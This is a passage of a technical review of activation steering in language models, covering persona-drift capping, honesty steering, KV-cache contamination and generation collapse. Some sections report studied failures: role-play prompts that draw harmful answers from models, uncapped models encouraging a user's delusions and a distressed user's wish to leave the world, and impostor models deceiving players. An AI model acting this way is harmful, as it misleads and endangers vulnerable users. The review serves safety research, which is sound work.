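The gains also varied by task. Steering raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 74.3% to 79.3% on school science questions but lowered it from 68.5% to 67.2% on grade-school maths. On harder maths problems, steering raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the step-by-step prompt lowered it to 62.7%. Steering also made the models write more, as in the experiment by He and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B's average answer grew from 156 to 297 tokens.

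Generation with a single edit took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as without steering, while activation steering took about 15 on the same graphics processor.

The experiment used single questions with fairly short answers, so it doesn't show whether an edit to the prompt would hold behaviour steady over forty turns. The edited position would also compete for attention with a growing number of later tokens. Editing the cache again every few turns might help, but each edit would affect the activations that produce the next entries, so some of the compounding could return.

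### Building steering into the weights

Some steering operations can become a permanent part of the model. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, changed the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. For a matrix W and a direction v, written as a column with transpose vᵀ, the new matrix is

W′ = W + a × v(vᵀW)

W′ adds 1 + a times as much to the projection on v as W would have. With a = 0.5, a contribution of 2 becomes 3, while a contribution of 0 stays at 0. This kind of steering can therefore strengthen a property only if the model already represents it to some degree. Setting a to −1 removes the contribution, which is a permanent form of directional ablation.

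A constant steering vector can't be merged into a weight matrix in this way because it doesn't depend on the activation, so it would need a separate bias term. A floor can't be merged either, since it changes only some activations. Methods that leave alone the activations that need no correction therefore still have to run during inference.

Glass and colleagues used this edit to make five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters answer more briefly. They measured average answer length on 300 questions, each with an instruction to be brief. They then trained the edited models further in two separate ways, with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model scores the answers.

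| | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|
| Original models | 107.8 |
| After the weight edit | 60.7 |
| Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | 68.6 |
| Edited, then RLHF | 59.4 |

Models without the edit averaged 95.9 tokens after the same RLHF training, so the training alone doesn't explain the short answers. Glass and colleagues report no equivalent brevity test for supervised fine-tuning, which makes that result harder to interpret. The effect of supervised fine-tuning also varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B's answers shortened further, from 85.1 to 70.2 tokens, while SOLAR-10.7B's grew from 72.1 to 128.2, slightly above their original 126.5.

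Supervised fine-tuning made SOLAR give long answers again, but across the five models it reversed at most 0.1% of the brevity edit's effect on the weights' projection along v. The training must have changed SOLAR's behaviour without undoing the edit, though Glass and colleagues did not identify how.

This tests whether steering survives further training, not a long sequence, but it shows that an intervention can remain in place after it stops affecting behaviour. In a long conversation, steering might likewise hold one projection steady while the behaviour changes through another mechanism, so evaluations need to measure the behaviour itself throughout.

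## Holding a model's persona in place by capping activations

Training teaches a chat model to answer as a helpful character, the Assistant, but the model can slip into other characters during a conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) call this persona drift in *The Assistant Axis*. They found a direction in the model's activations that tracks the drift, and they stopped the projection onto that direction from falling too low, a method they call activation capping. They measured both the projection and the behaviour it should predict. Their study is probably the best evidence so far that steering can steady a model's behaviour in conversation. But its main numerical result comes from single prompts, and the drift may depend more on what users say than on how long they talk.

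### Extracting the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they wrote 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive, and five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. Combining every prompt with every question gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model then classified each response as playing the role fully, partly or not at all.

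For each role, they averaged the residual-stream activations over the tokens of the responses that played it. They did the same for the default Assistant, using the same questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". The axis at each layer is a difference of means:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the vectors for fully played roles

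A high projection onto the axis means the model is acting like the Assistant. Both groups answer the same questions at the start of a conversation, so the axis can't simply represent position in the conversation, as it might if researchers compared late turns with early ones.

In a principal component analysis of the role vectors, the roles in all three models varied most along a line from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the default Assistant was close to the evaluator end. This line was similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. But activations represent more than persona. The components found in the role vectors accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chats, and much of the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the replies.

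Lu and colleagues then added vectors along the axis at every token. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt a role completely. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen", but when steered away from the Assistant it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a malicious character. Steering away increased harmful answers only slightly, perhaps because those prompts already worked most of the time.

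### Drift over 15 turns

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. Each domain had five invented users with 20 topics each, so each pairing of a tested model with a model playing the user produced 100 conversations per domain. There were 3,600 conversations in total, each up to 15 turns long. At each turn, they averaged the activations across conversations and projected the result onto the axis.

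The models mostly stayed within the Assistant's normal range in coding and writing. The projection ended up much lower in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, in all three models and with all three simulated users. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing, probably because users asked for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted most in philosophical discussions.

People checked that the transcripts sounded natural. The simulated users were told to talk like a human seeking help, but also that the purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior", so real users might cause less drift, or a different kind.

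A low projection makes harmful behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues used 2,750 opening turns to put the models into different roles, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The projection in the opening turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers, accounting for about 15 to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but models give more harmful answers as the demon. Harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant end, which is a good reason to keep a model there.

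### The capping rule

Activation capping applies this rule to every token:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis and τ is the threshold. Despite its name, the cap is the floor described earlier. It raises any projection below τ to τ and leaves the others unchanged.

This works only if v has length 1. If v had length 2, the same rule would raise h·v by four times the shortfall. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook since updated to cover the method, specifies a length of 1.

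Lu and colleagues set τ using the projections of 912,000 responses, some from the default Assistant and others in character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th best balanced reducing harm against preserving ability. To get a useful effect, they had to cap several neighbouring layers at once, and the best choices were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. This fits Shih and colleagues' finding that later layers can undo an edit made at only one layer.

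Capping probably changes many activations, although Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary for general readers, describes it as a light-touch method that leaves most behaviour untouched. Lu and colleagues note that the 25th-percentile threshold is close to the average projection of default Assistant responses. If those responses are spread evenly around their average, about half fall below the threshold, so the cap would often adjust a model that hasn't drifted. Most of these adjustments would be small, because the cap moves an activation only as far as the threshold.

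### Harmful answers and benchmarks

With the best settings, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Lu and colleagues report no capping results for Gemma.

The test used 1,100 prompts, each pairing a harmful question with an instruction to play someone who would answer it. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to 65.3 to 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% when they received the questions alone. Reducing the rates for the role prompts by 60% through capping would still leave harmful answers to 26 to 35% of them, well above the rates for the questions alone.

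Each test consisted of one prompt and one question, so the 60% figure measures resistance to a sudden push away from the Assistant, not how well capping prevents drift over many turns.

Capping left performance roughly unchanged on four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for general knowledge, GSM8k for grade-school maths and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved a few scores. These benchmarks contain fairly short, separate problems, so they don't test whether a capped model can still calculate correctly at turn 40 or remember a detail from turn 3.

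The results may also be a little optimistic. Lu and colleagues compared many combinations of layers and thresholds, then reported how the best one performed on the same kinds of test they had used to choose it. A fresh set of harmful prompts would give a fairer estimate.

They also report no control that caps activations along a random vector. Capping along the main direction of variation among roles, which is similar to the Assistant Axis, reduced harmful responses less than capping along the axis itself, so the exact direction seems to matter.

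### Replaying four conversations

The closest evidence on steering against drift comes from four conversations that Lu and colleagues replayed with capping. They kept the user's messages and had the capped model write new replies.

| Conversation | Without capping | With capping |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells Qwen to play a broker of inside information | Qwen gives unethical advice | Qwen keeps the role but refuses or suggests ethical alternatives |
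| A user comes to believe that Qwen is conscious | Qwen encourages the user's delusions | Qwen hedges and steers the user towards healthier behaviour |
| A user withdraws from other people | Qwen promises to be the user's constant companion | Qwen offers support and suggests contact with others |
| A distressed user grows attached to Llama | Llama endorses the user's wish to leave the world behind | Llama recognises the signs of serious distress |

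In the last three conversations, the uncapped model's projection fell as its replies got worse. In the insider-trading conversation, the projection started low because of the role prompt and rose as the user asked for explanations and practical advice, so Lu and colleagues say this conversation doesn't show persona drift. Qwen consistently gave unethical information early on, but after the projection returned to the normal range, Qwen refused a request about getting a fake passport in half of its attempts.

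A few ordinary questions did much to restore the model's usual behaviour without any steering, even though its earlier bad answers were still in the context. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiments, by contrast, errors in the context led to more errors. Persona may be easier to recover than a lost total, since a model can return to its default character without any information from earlier turns.

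Capping removed the initial drop in projection in the insider-trading conversation, and it must have done so by changing the text. Lu and colleagues measured the projection at the middle layer but capped much later layers, and changing a later layer can't affect an earlier one while the text stays the same. With capping, Qwen wrote a different reply, and processing that reply kept the middle layer in the normal range. If Lu and colleagues had measured the projection at the capped layers, a steady value would have shown only that the floor was in force.

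Reusing the user's messages puts the capped model under the same pressure as the uncapped one, which makes the comparison cleaner. It is also less realistic, because the user wrote those messages in response to the uncapped replies and might have said something quite different at turn 6 after a more careful answer at turn 5. Lu and colleagues found that this mismatch did not dramatically disrupt the conversations. A live test, in which the user can react to the capped model, would show whether the conversation calms down or the user finds new ways to pressure the model.

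Four conversations can't provide a success rate either. The researchers chose them because something went wrong in them, and also used them to check their choice of capping settings. Replaying a few hundred of the 3,600 simulated conversations and scoring every reply would be a much stronger test.

### Is the drift caused by length?

Lu and colleagues also examined which user messages came before a low projection. For each model, they turned about 15,000 messages into embeddings, vectors that represent meaning, and used these to predict the projection of the next reply. The embeddings predicted it well, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Emotional confessions and demands that the model reflect on its own nature tended to lower the projection. Technical questions and requests for specific edits kept it high.

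The same embeddings barely predicted how much the projection had changed since the previous reply, with an R² of 0.10. This can happen even if messages strongly affect the projection. Suppose an emotional message always gives a projection of 1 and a coding question always gives 4. An emotional message then lowers the projection by 3 after a coding question but leaves it unchanged after another emotional message. The change depends on the previous message too, even though the current message fully determines the projection.

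In this example, the projection falls during a conversation only because the user's messages become more emotional. It would be just as low if the user had begun with the last message, so nothing builds up inside the model over time. Projections onto the main direction of variation among roles gave some support for this reading. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations sometimes had low projections from the start, and some writing conversations moved back towards the Assistant as they went on.

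But the regression doesn't rule out an effect of length. Lu and colleagues seem to have pooled all four domains, so part of its success may come from distinguishing coding questions from personal confessions. Later messages also contain clues about the conversation so far, as they acknowledge. For example, "You're still hedging" makes sense only after the model has hedged. They don't report a test that would separate length from content, such as inserting the same message at turn 2 and turn 14 of otherwise similar conversations and comparing the projections.

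If message content is the main cause of drift, capping may be easier than if drift grew steadily, because the required correction would depend on the current message and need not increase with every turn. But the results would be weaker evidence about long sequences, because a short conversation with the same kind of message would need capping just as much.

#### Longer sessions and assigned roles

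Fifteen turns is also short compared with current coding-agent sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona drift, includes a coding session with 9,643 agent steps. It tests 23 models from 10 organisations and finds substantial drift in some, mainly in how they identify themselves and in their tone. Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model close to the Assistant may therefore not hold over thousands of steps, although the two projects tested different models and *ContextEcho* measures behaviour instead of activations.

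The benchmark also tests a remedy that needs no access to activations and so works on closed models. Inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens before the next question or task largely restored the intended tone, while summarising the earlier context did not reliably do so. Any test of capping in long sessions should include such an exchange as a comparison, since it adds little computation and can be used on closed models. No independent replication of capping seems to have appeared yet.

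Models also drift away from the roles and rules a prompt gives them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reviews earlier research on this, including a 2024 experiment in which Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds. They suggested that the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. Also in 2024, Yan and colleagues found that models forget a user's instructions and eventually return to their default way of responding.

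Capping along the Assistant Axis is unlikely to help with this kind of drift, and could make it worse, because the model is already moving towards its default persona. A company that wants its model to stay in character as a pirate would need an activation direction for the pirate persona.

### Correcting dishonesty

Another group of researchers used similar steering to make models more honest. They wrote 50 scenarios and had Llama 3.3 70B respond to each under an honest system prompt and a malicious one. A linear probe trained on the resulting activations gave them a direction for honesty and a boundary between honest and dishonest activations. They then compared three rules at one layer:

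- add the same vector to every token;
- move tokens on the dishonest side of the boundary to a fixed target on the honest side;
- push those tokens across the boundary by an amount proportional to their distance from it.

All three methods raised honesty on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict facts they know. It rose from 53.6% to 77.1% with the constant vector, 81.2% with the fixed target and 75.5% with the proportional push. Models also played Among Us, a game in which impostors have to deceive the other players. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the fixed target and to 80% with the proportional push.

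The rules differed much more in their side effects. A judge compared each steered model's answers to ordinary requests with the unsteered model's answers, so a win rate of 50% would mean no loss of quality. The constant vector and the fixed target each won about 9% of the time, while the proportional push won about 42%. The fixed target lowered quality because many tokens in ordinary answers were close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, and the rule moved all of them a long way.

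The threshold for activation capping also seems to lie within the normal range. Capping changes activations just below the threshold only slightly, so it is more like the proportional push, which may be why scores on the four benchmarks held up. But Lu and colleagues did not make this comparison for open-ended answers to ordinary requests, so their benchmarks could have missed a loss of quality.

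In the honesty experiments, a system prompt, the rules of a game or earlier training encouraged the misbehaviour from the first reply, so it did not develop gradually as the text grew. One experiment tested a Llama model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Steering towards the fixed target raised its honesty from 46.2% to 79.4%, but still left 24.2% of its answers misaligned, down from 40.7%.

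The direction used in that test came from the model before its harmful training, and it still worked afterwards. It might therefore also keep working through the smaller changes during a conversation, when the weights stay fixed. But Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction for factual answers could reverse its meaning within a single conversation about consciousness, one of the topics that caused the most persona drift.

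## What continuous steering does to long outputs

Continuous steering can damage a long output even when it works well on a short one. Each steered activation leaves altered keys and values in the KV cache, and later tokens attend to them while also receiving the steering vector. In one 2026 test of steering by ordinary addition, only 13% of the model's replies were fluent by the end of a 20-turn conversation. In another test, steering kept its effect up to the 50th paragraph and barely disturbed the text between edits. The results probably differ partly because the first test steered every token and the second only a few in a hundred.

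### How edits build up in the cache

Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length α to every token's activation at one layer. In the next layer, each token keeps its own copy of the vector, and attention adds more from earlier tokens, whose values now contain it too. The layer after that adds to this larger amount in the same way.

A rough model shows what the build-up depends on. Let f be the share of tokens in the context that the researcher steers, and suppose each layer copies a fraction ρ of the average shift in the context into every token. After n further layers,

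shift from the cache = f × α × [(1 + ρ)ⁿ − 1]

With α = 1, ρ = 0.1 and n = 8, the term in square brackets is 1.14. Steering every token (f = 1) shifts each one by a total of 2.14, of which 1.14 comes from the cache. Steering 4% of tokens (f = 0.04) shifts the unsteered ones by about 0.05. This calculation ignores MLPs, normalisation and the unevenness of real attention, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the build-up should still rise with the share of steered tokens.

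The effect of steering can build up only so far through the cache alone. A token can only read what earlier tokens had computed by the layer below, so as long as the text stays the same, an edit passes through at most as many attention steps as there are layers above it. Attention weights also sum to 1, so a thousand altered tokens don't have a thousand times the effect of one. However, the share f of steered tokens in the context does grow during a conversation. After a 500-token prompt, 100 steered tokens make up 17% of the context, and 4,500 make up 90%.

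Damage through the generated text has no such limit. If steering causes the model to choose an odd token, the model then reads that token at the bottom layer as ordinary input, which can make another odd token more likely. If damage keeps growing over thousands of tokens, the text is therefore probably contributing as well as the cache.

### Steering through attention

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the build-up "KV-cache contamination" in *Improving Activation Steering*, the project page for their paper *Prompt–Activation Duality*. They found that a steered model became less coherent from turn to turn, even when single replies looked good. A model controlled only by a prompt stayed stable under the same protocol, so conversation length alone can't explain the loss of coherence.

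Kang and colleagues' remedy imitates a system prompt, which influences later tokens through attention because part of each head's output comes from the prompt's values. They extract these contributions and use them as the steering signal, with a gate that sets how strongly it applies to each token. The resulting changes are smaller than a typical steering vector and enter at the attention step, so later computation can process them much as it would the effect of a real prompt.

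With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and persona traits, average coherence drift was −18.6 under standard steering and −1.9 under the new method. Trait expression at turn 10 was 78.0% and 93.1%, respectively, so standard steering lost more coherence and also gave weaker control. These are averages for one fairly small model, and ten turns is a short conversation.

The comparison with prompting shows that steering caused the damage, but not how much of it came through the cache, because the steered model also had its own deteriorating replies in the context. Having the unsteered model reread the transcript with a fresh cache after each turn would separate the two effects. The new method also changes the cache, since any change to a head's output changes the keys and values in later layers. Its advantage must therefore come from smaller or better-placed changes.

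### Twenty turns with a cleaner vector

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) still steered the residual stream at every token, but they changed how they built the vector to remove the topic, style and length information that a difference of means can pick up along with the intended concept.

They start from the difference between the average activation for the target concept and the average over all concepts. They then score each possible direction w by how far activations spread along it:

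score(w) = average of (h·w)² for the target concept − r × average of (h·w)² for the other concepts

Here h is an activation after subtracting the overall average, and r sets how much spread among the other concepts lowers a direction's score. If r = 1, a direction with an average of 9 for the target and 1 for the others scores 8, while a topic direction with averages of 4 and 5 scores −1. The method keeps the highest-scoring directions and removes the rest of the vector. Finding these directions takes one standard matrix calculation and no training.

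To test whether the filtering removes unwanted content, Xenos and colleagues built vectors for ten concepts, using examples that came about 90% from a single topic. Without filtering, the vectors pointed mostly along the topic (cosine similarity 0.85), and their steering score was 46% lower than with balanced examples. The filtered vectors were almost unrelated to the topic (0.07) and kept 88% of their score, even though the method had no topic labels.

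The long test used Qwen3-8B and five concepts, such as islands and geographical locations or negative critiques of art. Each method produced 30 conversations of 20 turns, with up to 300 tokens per reply and a fixed series of follow-up questions. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The table shows the percentage of replies that scored at least 1, averaged over the first three turns and over the last three. "Standard addition" is Panickssery and colleagues' difference-of-means method.

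| | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered vector | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Standard addition | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Linear-AcT, a fitted map of the activations | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

With standard addition, the model expressed the concept as often at the end as at the start, but it became less fluent and fell into repetition loops. With the system prompt, the replies stayed fluent but mentioned the concept less often as the output went on. A single score for "steering success" would hide this difference, which matters when fixing a drifting model because a weakening prompt needs reinforcement, while an overloaded model needs less steering.

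Only 65% of replies under standard addition were fluent in the first three turns. Xenos and colleagues chose each method's settings on the first turn, so a weaker version of standard addition might have done worse at the start and better at the end. The filtered vector also lost fluency over time, from 98% to 83%, which suggests it slows the damage but doesn't stop it. Its final lead over prompting, 80% to 71%, comes from 30 conversations and could easily shrink in a larger test. Few people need a model to keep mentioning islands, so the task is also rather artificial.

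The effect of Azizi and colleagues' cleaned vectors grew more slowly over 100 tokens, which also supports the cache explanation. If an unwanted component enters the cache at every token, even a small one could eventually cause problems. However, neither study separates the effect of the cache from that of the generated text, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

### Repetition, early endings and restarts

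*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* examines these failures in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using standard addition to steer seven behaviours relevant to alignment. It distinguishes repetition collapse from truncation collapse, where the output breaks off. Both began abruptly under certain conditions. How easily the model collapsed depended on the behaviour and on whether the vector was added or subtracted, so a strength that is safe in one direction may not be safe in the other.

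Steering only the early tokens reduced collapse while preserving the steering effect. This is consistent with the vector building up in the cache, since fewer entries then contain it, but also with the simpler explanation that less steering does less damage. Zhu and Zhu's tests of prefix steering gave similar results on shorter tasks.

The generated text can also counteract the steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday tasks and ideas while steering every generated token towards an unrelated concept. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting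 and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although the steering was still on.

A judge model counted such restarts in 4,877 steered answers. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of them and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Models recovered most often at intermediate strengths, where the answer went visibly off topic but the model could still write coherently. The researchers used a setting that discourages repetition, so their outputs probably understate how often strong steering ends in loops.

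The off-topic text alone seems to be enough to trigger a restart, so the model need not sense the steering. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and those restarts succeeded about 95% of the time. In the matched comparison, the steered model restarted in only 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Continued steering therefore reduced both how often the model restarted and how often a restart succeeded.

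They then tested whether good text in the context protects later text from the steering. Across 447 restarts, they scored how relevant the steered model's continuation was under three conditions:

- With no earlier text, the score was 8.7.
- After a passage of on-topic text written without steering, it was 30.4.
- After the restart that the model had actually written, it was 54.5.

On-topic text clearly helps, and the model's own correction helps more than other text of the same length. McKenzie and colleagues can't say why. The correction may be a better guide to what should come next, or it may engage some internal process. They found 26 features related to these restarts. Setting those features to zero cut the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features did not lower it.

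This result is mixed for steering against drift. The researchers point out that the same tendency could weaken a helpful correction, because a model cannot distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering. But they steered towards topics unrelated to the question. A correction that pushes the model back towards its task should conflict less with the text, which might even reinforce it, though the researchers did not test this.

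### Steering only at paragraph breaks

The best evidence against harmful build-up comes from *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), which shortens a reasoning model's answers by making it doubt itself less. Vitenko derived the steering direction using two other models, one that describes an activation in words and one that turns a description back into an activation. He took 35 points in one solution where the reasoning model was about to question its work, and edited each description to predict the next step of the solution instead. The steering direction is the average change this made to the reconstructed activations.

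VERS adds this direction only at the ends of paragraphs, about 36 times per answer. Each edit is large; at the main setting for Qwen3-1.7B, the added vector has the same norm as the activation.

Vitenko used 120 questions, most of them grade-school maths, to check whether the effect changes over the course of an answer. Steering reduced the share of paragraphs that opened with a marker of doubt, such as "Wait", from 41.8% to 0.4% among the 6th to 10th paragraphs, and from 46.8% to 0.0% among the 31st to 50th. Random vectors of the same length, added in the same places, left the rate close to normal throughout. Repetition fell over the course of the steered answers, and paragraphs stayed about the same length.

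This test used an earlier version of the direction. The steered answers were also shorter, so fewer would have reached a 31st paragraph, and the figures for late paragraphs may come from an unusual group of answers. On hard competition problems, the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers. The measure counts only English markers, so it would have missed any doubts expressed in Chinese.

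A second test isolates the effect of steering through the cache. Vitenko ran the text of 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, once with steering and once without. Right after a steered paragraph break, steering changed the next token's probability by a median factor of 793. Steering could affect all the other tokens only through the cache, and 99.1% of their probabilities changed by less than about 20%. Only 30 of 1.9 million changed by more than a factor of 10.

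The conversation studies lack a test like this one, which shows that a large edit can have a strong local effect but almost no effect on later predictions. The test doesn't measure damage that builds up through the text.

Vitenko suggests that the edits don't accumulate because they occur at only 3 to 5% of tokens. The share was nearer 1% in the replayed answers. The rough model from earlier predicts very little accumulation at either rate, but Vitenko did not vary the share of steered tokens to test this.

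Sparse steering can still make answers run to the token limit. Qwen3-235B used fewer tokens on hard problems at a steering strength of 1.5, but at a strength of 2, 39% of its answers looped until they reached the limit. Reversing the steering direction in the 1.7-billion-parameter model made it express much more doubt, and at full strength 55% of its answers reached the limit, compared with 0.75% without steering. This matches the finding that collapse depends on the sign of the vector, although some of the extra length is to be expected from a vector that adds doubt.

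A stable effect on behaviour didn't guarantee correct answers. VERS shortened outputs by 45.8% on the full set of grade-school maths problems, and accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 7 points, possibly because steering removed some checks the model needed.

### When the long text is the input

A long context can weaken steering, or make steering more harmful, even if the model writes only a short answer. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering that adds a vector to attention queries instead of the residual stream. If r is the steering vector, λ its strength, and k₁ and k₂ the keys of two earlier tokens, steering changes the gap between their attention scores by

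λ × r·(k₁ − k₂) / √d

where d is the number of entries in a key. If the vector raised every token's score equally, nothing would happen, because softmax depends only on the gaps. Any other vector moves attention from some tokens to others.

When steering narrows the gap between the attention score of the token holding the answer and the scores of other tokens, the same reduction does more damage in a longer text. Suppose the answer token has a score of 12 and all other tokens score 0. It receives 99% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens and 91% among 16,000. If steering narrows the gap to 9, those shares fall to 89% and 34%. Real attention is more complex, but this example shows how steering can seem harmless in short tests and still make a model miss a fact in a long document.

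Luo and colleagues found that attention is usually concentrated on a few tokens. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. Ordinary query steering often moved attention away from these tokens. In one set of maths problems, the steered model stopped using the price of a pizza given in the prompt and wrote that the prompt didn't include it.

Preventing every shift in attention is not an option, because that also removes most of the steering effect. Their method, SKOP, protects only the gap between the important tokens and the rest:

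1. On ordinary tasks, find the tokens that together receive 80% of a head's attention.
2. Subtract the keys of the remaining tokens from the keys of these important ones, and find the main directions among the differences.
3. Remove those directions from the steering vector, in the 20% of heads where it would otherwise disturb attention most.

The stored keys don't change. SKOP changes the steering vector so that it no longer pulls the query away from the important keys but can still shift attention among the important tokens.

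On Llama-3.1-8B, grade-school maths accuracy was 75.2% without steering, 22.5% with ordinary query steering and 66.6% with SKOP. SKOP steered the model nearly as strongly as ordinary query steering did, with a corrigibility score of 3.19 compared with 3.22 on a scale from 1 to 4.

In the long-context test, Luo and colleagues hid facts in up to 16,000 tokens of text and asked the model to find them while steering it to put its whole response in quotation marks. The table gives percentages.

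| | 1K tokens | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts found, no steering | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Facts found, query steering | 99.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| Facts found, SKOP | 99.8 | 99.5 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 88.2 |
| Quotation marks, query steering | 88.5 | 82.3 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 36.4 |
| Quotation marks, SKOP | 84.6 | 82.1 | 79.8 | 76.5 | 71.6 |

Ordinary query steering did almost no harm up to 2,000 tokens but lowered accuracy by 25 points at 16,000. It also became much worse at producing the intended quotation marks. SKOP recovered more than half of that accuracy loss at 16,000 tokens and kept most of the formatting effect.

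The unsteered model found nearly every fact at every length tested, so it reached no degradation threshold in this range. Steering caused the decline, and SKOP reversed part of it. The answers were short, so build-up over a long output can't explain the decline. Luo and colleagues tested one model with one formatting rule. Their analysis of attention doesn't carry over directly to residual-stream steering, which changes keys, values and MLP outputs as well as queries.

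#### Guidance stored outside the conversation

In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the steering content into the attention layers. They run a short text, such as a description of a personality trait, through the model and store the resulting keys and values as a separate memory. Selected layers can then attend to this memory alongside the conversation, although the text never appears in the conversation.

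In ordinary attention, such a memory would lose influence as the conversation grew. Suppose it has 10 entries with a score of 2 and every token in the conversation scores 0. The memory gets 42% of the attention when there are 100 tokens and less than 1% when there are 10,000. Liu and colleagues instead compare the average strength of each source, so a source doesn't get more attention for being longer. In the same example, the memory gets 88% however long the conversation is. They also store the keys without a position, so the memory doesn't become more distant as the text grows.

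Researchers tested how long steering lasts by putting a long passage in the opposite style before the conversation. This puts the model in a position similar to having already drifted, except that the researchers supplied the passage. With Qwen3-30B, every method weakened as the passage grew, but the stored memory weakened least on average. Prompting dropped sharply on the two hardest traits, dismissive and anxious, while standard addition was steadier.

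They also tested changes of style during conversations of 8, 16 or 24 turns. Each score is the judged strength of the new style minus that of the old one. At 24 turns, Qwen3-30B scored 0.34 with a prompt given only at the start, 0.50 with standard addition and 0.65 with the stored memory. On Llama-3.1-8B, standard addition scored slightly higher than the memory (1.38 versus 1.34). The memory lowered the judged quality of replies in both models. For Qwen at 24 turns, quality was 8.54 with the prompt, 8.37 with standard addition and 7.80 with the memory.

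Standard addition did little harm to quality over 24 turns in this test, but it ruined fluency over 20 turns in the test by Xenos and colleagues.

### Why the results differ

The size of each edit can't be the whole explanation, and the total amount of steering may matter more. Both Vitenko and Xenos et al. set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length. VERS used a strength of 1, the highest Xenos et al. allowed, but at only 1 to 5% of tokens, which averages 0.01 to 0.05 over all tokens. The lowest non-zero strength Xenos et al. tried was 0.1 at every token, at least twice that average.

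Steering frequency can't explain everything either. The filtered vector and standard addition both steered every token and added the vector by the same rule, yet after 20 turns one gave fluent replies 83% of the time and the other 13%. Either the vector's direction mattered, or the two ran at different strengths. The planted-topic experiment makes it plausible that direction matters, but confirming this would require a comparison at equal strength.

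The position of the edit probably matters too. A paragraph break is a natural place to change course, and the rest of the paragraph can then follow from the new opening. Steering in the middle of a word or calculation lacks this advantage. Vitenko also added his random vectors at paragraph breaks, and they did little damage. This is consistent with the idea, but he did not try the same number of edits at other positions.

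The task may also matter. VERS steers a model towards the next step of a solution, which the existing text already supports, whereas steering towards islands in an unrelated reply has to overcome the text at every token. McKenzie and colleagues showed that on-topic text in the context reduces the effect of off-topic steering, so steering might work at a much lower strength when the text agrees with it. Drift correction would then be easier early on, while most of the context is still good, and harder once the model has written a lot of bad text.

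One experiment could test several of these conjectures. It would use a single vector and model, steer 4%, 20% or 100% of tokens, and repeat each condition with the average strength held constant. Replaying every transcript with and without steering, as Vitenko did, would show how much of any damage came from the cache.

Activation capping falls between the extremes, since it may make small changes to about half of all tokens. The four conversations that Lu and colleagues replayed showed no sign of collapse, but a coding session of several thousand steps would put far more altered entries in the cache.

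## Tests on counting, where accuracy collapses at a known length

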